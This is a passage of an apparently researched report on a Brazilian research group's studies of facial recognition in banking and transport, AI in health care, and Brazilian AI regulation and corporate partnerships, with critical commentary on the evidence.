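Arbix also studied facial recognition in banking with Brandão and four other colleagues. Banks in Brazil approve some loans after checking the customer's face, and some customers go to court over loans they say they never took out. *An analysis of facial recognition in banking disputes through data scraping* (Oliveira, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) draws on decisions in such disputes, which the team collected with software from São Paulo's Court of Appeal.

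The same team had reported in 2023 that the court ruled for the bank in every case of this kind. The judges considered an AI system hard to deceive and therefore expected the customer to prove the fraud, although Brazilian consumer law usually shifts the burden of proof to the company when the customer is the weaker party. These rulings illustrate Arbix's concern about opacity better than the bus studies do, because a customer can hardly prove a mistake by a system that only the bank can inspect. The rulings can't be used to estimate how often the banks' systems were wrong, because a court sees only the disputes that people bring, and judges who assume the software is reliable will rarely record an error.

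Claimants have done better in a wider range of cases. In a survey of court decisions, the law firm TozziniFreire found that appeal courts upheld 64% of claims for compensation over AI failures, according to Biometric Update's *Brazilians are winning court claims for AI failures, including on facial recognition*. The firm counted 140 decisions in which AI was the direct cause of the lawsuit. This finding and the C4AI team's can both be true, since the survey covers many kinds of failure across the country and the team studied one kind of loan dispute in one court.

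### Later evidence on facial recognition

Almost forty Brazilian cities had begun using facial recognition for public safety, transport or border control by March 2024, when Cambridge University Press published *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil*. The country still had no law specifically about the technology.

In independent research from the same year, the Center for Security and Citizenship Studies (CESeC) and the Public Policy and Internet Laboratory (LAPIN) examined projects in all five regions of Brazil. They concluded that police and security agencies were using facial recognition without meeting minimum standards of transparency, according to Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition*. This agrees with the C4AI group's finding on buses. However, the LGPD applies to transport agencies but largely exempts public security, so the transport agencies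 rated "Very Low" had less excuse for poor transparency.

O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) quotes specialists who warned that more than half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil had involved the wrong person. That proportion can be high even if the software rarely makes a mistake. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, of whom 20 are wanted. The system recognizes 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 30 of the others, an error rate of 0.03%. If police act on all 48 alerts, 30 of the stops (62.5%) will involve the wrong person.

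The policing figure therefore can't be used as an error rate for buses. Police cameras compare each passerby with a list of wanted people, most of whom are elsewhere. A bus camera compares each passenger with one photograph, and most passengers probably own the card they use. If the camera wrongly rejected even 1% of owners, 100,000 trips by card owners would produce 1,000 false alarms.

To measure bias, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026), in *UFPR-PEs*, built a test set from public videos of elected Brazilian politicians, whose self-declared race or color is on the official record. They kept the difficult images, such as those degraded by video compression. Accuracy varied substantially with image quality, and the researchers concluded that differences in accuracy between racial groups could be interpreted only by also considering how hard the images were to recognize.

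The same problem could arise on buses. If one group more often travels at night or on vehicles with old cameras, some of the extra errors for that group will come from the images and some from the software. The harm to passengers is the same either way, but the city needs to know whether to replace the cameras or the software. No city can determine this from the test set, because it contains videos of politicians rather than a sample of people using free bus passes.

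The use of facial recognition on Rio's transport has grown. According to a supplier's announcement on PresseBox, about 11,000 devices capture faces across the city's transport system and support a ticketing app meant for more than four million users a day. Global Mass Transit's *Rio Metro commences installation of facial biometric equipment* (November 2025) reported that the metro had begun installing the technology to stop misuse of free passes and of a subsidized ticket for journeys between municipalities.

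A 2016 decree by Rio's state government keeps the images in state databases, forbids operators to pass them on without official consent and punishes improper use, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil Rio de Janeiro to get facial recognition equipped intercity buses*. These rules protect privacy, but a passenger whom the camera wrongly rejects also needs the right to finish the journey and have a person review the case. The 2021 study looked for these rights.

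In *Use of facial biometrics to control benefits and gratuities in Public Transport*, Soares, Ribeiro and Dias (2024) studied what the technology contributed to preventing lost revenue in Ilhéus, a city in Bahia. Lower spending on free travel would not prove that the cameras work, because free trips may fall when people stop borrowing cards, but also when the system turns away people who are entitled to them. Telling the two apart would require checking the identities of rejected passengers.

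### AI in health care

Arbix and Veiga wrote the concluding chapter, on public policy, of NIC.br's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024), a book-length study of the Brazilian health sector. Graziela Castello, Monise Picanço, Priscila Vieira and Brandão wrote the chapters on the study's methods and its field research, which CEBRAP staff coordinated. Brandão, who had by then joined NIC.br as a researcher, also reviewed the literature.

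The study combines that review and an article on transparency in Brazilian regulation with guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union. For the field research, the team gathered views on the risks and opportunities of AI from researchers, health facility managers, public officials, companies and health professionals. Qualitative research like this can uncover problems that a questionnaire would miss, but it can't show how many hospitals have them or whether a diagnostic tool is accurate.

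In the prologue, Heimar Marin, the study's scientific coordinator, identifies a serious gap in the international evidence. Many researchers compare models on a single set of health data, using one part to build the models and a smaller part to test them. They rarely test the models on data from elsewhere, and very few measure clinical impact. A program might therefore do well on records from the hospital whose data was used to build it, but badly at another with different patients or equipment. Marin adds that few courses for health professionals teach digital health, and even fewer teach AI.

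Arbix and Veiga are more optimistic. They argue that AI, used responsibly, could widen access to Brazil's public health service, the Unified Health System (SUS), especially for the poorest. They rely heavily on the growth of telehealth. Private insurers' figures show more than 30 million remote consultations in 2023, compared with 11 million from 2020 to the end of 2022. But remote consultations depend mostly on a phone or video connection. The figures show that patients and doctors have accepted remote care, but they don't measure how much AI contributed or whether patients' health improved.

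The chapter repeats the concern of Arbix's 2020 essay that neural networks are black boxes, and its authors want AI to work with doctors instead of replacing them. They also summarize six WHO guidelines, which include human control of health decisions, training data from diverse populations and constant evaluation of AI tools. They finish with ten recommendations for a national strategy:

- Give priority to AI in telehealth, connecting primary care with more complex treatment.
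- Introduce management systems that collect SUS data in real time.
- Encourage the sharing of electronic medical records.
- Train and retrain health professionals, including by remote means.
- Protect the population through ethical rules and specific AI legislation.
- Encourage research on applications that improve care or public management.
- Support advanced research that links universities with companies and has measurable results.
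- Use the state's purchasing power to promote innovation and the transfer of technology.
- Consider an observatory to follow trends and evaluate public projects.
- Ensure that the SUS follows ethical rules based on transparency and reliability.

These are Arbix and Veiga's policy judgments, and not all of them come from the study's field research. In a footnote, they attribute some of these judgments to analyses in a 2022 health proposal for São Paulo. SindHosp, the association of the state's private hospitals and clinics, organized the proposal with technical advice from CEBRAP. Private providers have a commercial interest in several of the measures, particularly public purchasing.

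The list also puts expanding the use of AI ahead of proving that it works. Because of the lack of outside testing that Marin describes, a cautious strategy would require evidence that a tool works on Brazilian patients before the SUS adopted it widely. The proposed observatory could evaluate projects, but Arbix and Veiga suggest only that the government consider creating one. They don't ask hospitals to publish error rates for different groups of patients in any of their ten recommendations, although the WHO's concern about biased data is a reason to do so.

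### Published results and the group's goals

AI Humanity set itself seven goals. The goal on biometrics has the clearest published results, in the studies of buses and bank loans. The goal of developing the debate on ethics and regulation has also led to publications, including Arbix's essay and the health chapter.

There is less evidence on work and skills. The BrCris page *Rodrigo Brandão de Andrade e Silva* describes research at C4AI on how new technologies affect the labor market, for instance by creating demand for people who label data, but it gives no findings. The health chapter's advice on training covers only that sector and includes no measurements of employment or skills.

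The group had planned to classify Brazilian companies by their ethics and compare them with foreign firms, but none of the transport, banking or health studies does either. The studies also do not address social robots or how the quality of public information affects democracy. The center's many other publications may cover these subjects.

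## Public positions on universities, companies and regulation

Arbix has also given opinions on AI in talks and articles for a wider audience. These are good evidence of what Arbix wants from universities, companies and governments, but they contain no new research and do little to show that these proposals would work.

### The duty to study ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. C4AI's *Events History* lists nine events on chatbots in the following year, eight of them between February and June. Two feature Arbix: a dialogue dated 18 March 2023, and an event dated 21 April whose title states that the university has an obligation to study ChatGPT and show its defects and virtues.

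A university would fail in this duty if it banned ChatGPT or adopted it without testing it. Outside researchers could audit ChatGPT by counting its mistakes, but they could not trace a mistake to its source because OpenAI had not published the model or its training data.

### Corporate control and a national ecosystem

A year later, Arbix wrote the introduction to an issue of *Revista USP*, a journal of the university, on AI in scientific research. In *Potencial e riscos da IA na ciência*, Arbix (2024) calls AI the most powerful technology humanity has created, and too important for a few giant corporations to control almost completely. He says that since 2016 the lead in AI has passed from universities to corporate laboratories, whose data and computers make their owners stronger than most countries. He adds that these companies expand AI while pressuring governments and hindering efforts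 to regulate it.

Arbix dismisses the industry's self-regulation as a pretense. He argues that it has no effect and prolongs the policy that has governed digital technology since the 1970s, which he says led to today's mass disinformation. The introduction doesn't test this claim. It cites Stanford University's AI Index for a 26-fold rise in AI incidents and controversies between 2012 and 2021, but by 2021 far more organizations were using AI and more people were watching for failures. A fairer test would compare companies under binding rules with similar companies that had only their own codes of conduct.

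Arbix concludes that governments everywhere have an obligation to limit the research, development and use of AI before the damage is done. He also wants rules that do not suffocate creativity and innovation. He welcomes the international declarations of 2023, including the one that Brazil and 27 other countries signed with the European Union at Bletchley Park in Britain, but points out that few governments had passed laws with real force. He made the same case for enforceable rules in 2020, but now directs it more at governments than at the writers of ethics codes. He still doesn't say which limits would protect the public and which would suffocate research.

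Brazil lacks computing infrastructure, semiconductors and access to the data behind large language models, so Arbix calls for a national AI "ecosystem" with its own rules and institutions. It would urgently train professionals and make better use of data held by public bodies such as the health service, the statistics bureau IBGE and Inep, the institute for education statistics. Arbix thinks that without it Brazil will struggle to help create global institutions to govern AI.

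Public data is probably the most practical part of this plan, because Brazil already has it. A foreign company can outspend the country on chips but can't easily reproduce its national health records. Those records also contain some of the most sensitive information a state holds, and the introduction doesn't discuss who should have access to them or on what terms. It describes the industry as moving both toward ever larger models that cost billions of dollars and toward smaller, open models meant to keep up with them. It doesn't recommend either direction, though Brazil could more easily afford the second.

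### The decline in disruptive research

Much of the introduction is enthusiastic about AI in science. Arbix lists advances from 2023 that he thinks scientists could hardly have made without AI. One is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is clearly an AI achievement. The list also includes a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, two drugs for diabetes and obesity, and a malaria vaccine, but Arbix doesn't explain what AI contributed to any of them.

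He then turns to a study published in *Nature* in 2023, which covered 45 million papers over some sixty years. The number of papers had grown, but not the number that opened new fields. By the study's measure, a paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the older work it drew on. Arbix gives four possible reasons for the decline:

1. Scientists can't keep up with accumulated knowledge, so they pick safe topics close to the leading authors and journals.
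2. Funding has not grown with research.
3. Pressure to publish discourages experiment and boldness.
4. Existing methods and theories are nearly exhausted.

Arbix says that AI can clearly help with all four. This is plausible for the first, since AI can search and summarize a literature too large for anyone to read, and for the fourth, since AI is itself a new method. It is doubtful for the other two. AI may make some research cheaper, but universities still have to pay salaries, and most can't afford the largest models. If universities keep rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish, a tool that speeds up writing will probably lead to a greater number of cautious papers. Arbix cites a *Nature* survey of 1,600 scientists in which more than 30% used generative AI to help draft papers and 15% used it to generate hypotheses.

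### Human feedback and disputed values

In the introduction, Arbix also discusses alignment, which he describes as getting AI systems to respond in keeping with human values. Companies try to prevent racist and sexist answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes answers like the ones they approved more likely. Arbix objects that human values differ between people and change over time, so the judges have no single standard to apply.

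Suppose 100 people rate a joke, and 80 find it harmless while 20, all from the group it is about, find it insulting. A model trained on the average rating will learn that the joke is acceptable. Hiring 1,000 raters in the same proportions would not help. The ratings also reflect opinions from the year the company collected them, and they stay the same until it pays for new ones.

Feedback can also miss a bias that appears only when answers are compared. Arbix cites an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues at the Allen Institute, who asked five chatbots questions in African American English and in standard English. The chatbots responded differently, which the researchers interpreted as covert racism. A rater who sees one polite answer at a time has no reason to object to it. Arbix suggests that such prejudice reflects a lack of diversity among AI developers. That may be part of the cause,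 but a model trained on the same internet text by a more diverse team would inherit many of the same associations.

### The chair in responsible AI

On 2 December 2025, USP launched a chair in responsible AI, created with Google, at its Institute of Advanced Studies. The chair's leader is Carlos Américo Pacheco, an engineer and economist who had headed FAPESP for nine years. Arbix gave the speech introducing Pacheco and wrote the launch article with him and Alexandre Freire, a senior director of engineering at Google who works on privacy, safety and user protection.

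The speech rejects technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. In *De olho no futuro*, Arbix (2025) says the course of AI is in dispute and that the possible paths would affect people differently, especially the most vulnerable. The chair's founders are therefore neither dazzled by AI nor "neo-Luddites" expecting an apocalypse. Both attitudes discourage people from trying to change the technology. Arbix had already argued in 2024 that neither uncritical acceptance nor powerless criticism could alter its course.

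Other parts of the speech come close to the determinism Arbix rejects. He says that AI forces humanity to renegotiate its agreements and habits in order to survive, and that no country, government or university can do without it. These statements are consistent with the rest of the speech only if societies will inevitably adopt AI but can still choose how. On that view, a city can decide how to run facial recognition on its buses, while a more thorough rejection of determinism would also let it decide not to have the cameras.

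In the speech, Arbix defined responsible AI as AI that extends human action and thought instead of replacing them. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how an organization uses it, since a hospital could use the same diagnostic software to give its doctors a second opinion or to employ fewer doctors. The launch article's definition is closer to a developer's list of product requirements: AI should be safe, protect privacy, reduce risks and include safeguards against misuse. Pacheco and colleagues also describe responsibility for developing AI as collective, whereas Arbix had argued in 2020 that creators bear more responsibility as their algorithms become more autonomous. Sharing responsibility among universities, companies and governments may encourage cooperation, but it leaves unclear whom an injured person should sue.

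The chair plans to work on regulation, the labor market and the security of AI systems, and to train students and professionals. It won't design algorithms, which Arbix says its members can't do. It began recruiting in 2026. In the published result of a call dated 25 June, the institute ranked three of the five applicants for a postdoctoral fellowship attached to the chair (IEA-USP, 2026).

### Company partners and independence

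The giant corporations that Arbix criticized in 2024 plainly include Google, which he calls one of the world's leaders in AI. C4AI had already relied on IBM for a quarter of its original budget. In the launch speech, Arbix acknowledged that a company is a different kind of institution from a university and that disagreements might arise, but said that permanent dialogue and mutual respect would overcome them. His main reason for approaching Google was that Brazil has to learn, absorb and develop AI quickly. Google was also open to working with the university and to investing more in the country.

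The best argument against this reply is in Arbix's own writing. He had called ethics codes inadequate because most lacked enforcement, and he had called self-regulation a pretense. In both cases, he was unwilling to rely on a company's goodwill where its interests might differ from the public's. A partnership that depends on dialogue and respect also relies on that goodwill. Dialogue can clear up misunderstandings, but Google and a regulator could still want different laws.

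In December 2024, shortly before the Senate voted on Brazil's AI bill, Brasil de Fato reported that Google and Meta were among those resisting it, along with the National Confederation of Industry. A year later, Google was a partner in a chair that intended to propose regulation.

Google could gain from this without suppressing any findings if the chair studied skills and technical safety but not the power of large companies. The launch article covers bias, privacy, disinformation, training and infrastructure, but not corporate control, with which Arbix had opened the 2024 introduction. It also promotes Google's plans to open an engineering office at São Paulo's Institute for Technological Research and hire Brazilian professionals, so the company could benefit directly from the training. One launch article is a small sample, though. Arbix's speech that day, which he gave alone, doesn't raise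 corporate control either, possibly out of courtesy to a new partner.

Arbix only hints at another argument for the partnership, which is that researchers who have no contact with the leading companies may misjudge how their systems work and propose rules that fail. C4AI's events also give some reassurance about its openness. In October 2021, the center held a discussion of AI regulation between Eduardo Bismarck, a federal deputy, and Fabio Rua of IBM, which funded the center and had a business interest in the subject. But the day before, C4AI had held an event on facial recognition in policing with Pablo Nunes of CESeC, which later criticized how Brazilian police use the technology. The humanities group's own studies are less useful for judging its independence because they dealt with city governments, banks and health care rather than IBM.

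Neither the speech nor the launch article states how much Google contributes, who chooses the chair's research topics or whether the company can review work before publication. According to the article, *Valor Econômico*, the business newspaper that published it, will have a seat on the chair's council, so the newspaper will have a role in a chair it may report on. The postdoctoral call is more encouraging because it cites USP's own resolutions as its rules, which suggests that the university selects the researchers. A guaranteed right to publish without Google's approval would matter more, as would research by the chair that supported a legal duty Google opposed.

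### Brazil's AI bill and national plan

Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), Brazil's AI bill as introduced in the Senate, included transparency, explainability and auditability among its principles. It also required that people be able to contest decisions, that decisions be traceable so that a particular person or company could be held responsible, and that victims receive full compensation. These principles closely match what Arbix called for in his 2020 essay. They were also common in international guidelines by then, so the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced the bill.

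The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed almost 200 amendments. The approved text classifies AI systems by risk, based on their impact on human life and fundamental rights, and sets different rules for each level (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The essay had not offered a way to decide which systems need the strictest treatment.

The bill has moved slowly in the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate sent it there on 17 March 2025, according to the Senate's official record (Senado Federal, 2023, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A special committee then held 12 public hearings between May and September (summarized in Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). On 9 June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the deputies had an understanding with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Such an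 understanding matters because a bill amended by the Chamber has to return to the Senate. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the text, was also still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*.

In July Congress postponed the vote again, until after the 2026 elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). Ribeiro was still in charge of the bill on 25 August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). As of August, Brazil had a bill close to what Arbix asked for in 2020 but no general AI law, and people harmed by automated decisions still had to rely on the LGPD and other existing laws.

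Enforcement may depend on a second bill. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) described a companion proposal from the federal government to create a national system for regulating and governing AI. The newspaper also warned that the main bill, if deputies left it unchanged, could create uncertainty instead of the predictability it promised. Arbix prefers to address such worries through experimentation, and the launch article recommends regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies test a technology under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox can reveal practical problems before a rule applies to everyone, though a short trial with few users may miss errors that are rare or mostly affect a minority.

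The AI bill will not by itself provide the infrastructure that Arbix wants. Ribeiro asked Congress to prioritize incentives for data centers but ruled out adding them to his text, Sobreira (2026) reported in June in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. A separate government proposal that also bears on corporate control, PL 4675/2025, would impose special competition and transparency duties on big technology companies, according to Bahia Notícias' *Motta adiou a votação de projeto do governo que prevê a regulação*. It would also give the competition authority, Cade, wider powers over large digital platforms. Motta postponed the vote on that bill too, on 17 November 2026, and expected it to take place the following week, Vilanova (2026) reported in *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*.

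The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan of 2024 is closer to Arbix's call for an ecosystem because it is a public investment program. In December 2025, the launch article counted the plan among Brazil's positive steps but said the country still urgently needed a leap in digital infrastructure and training.
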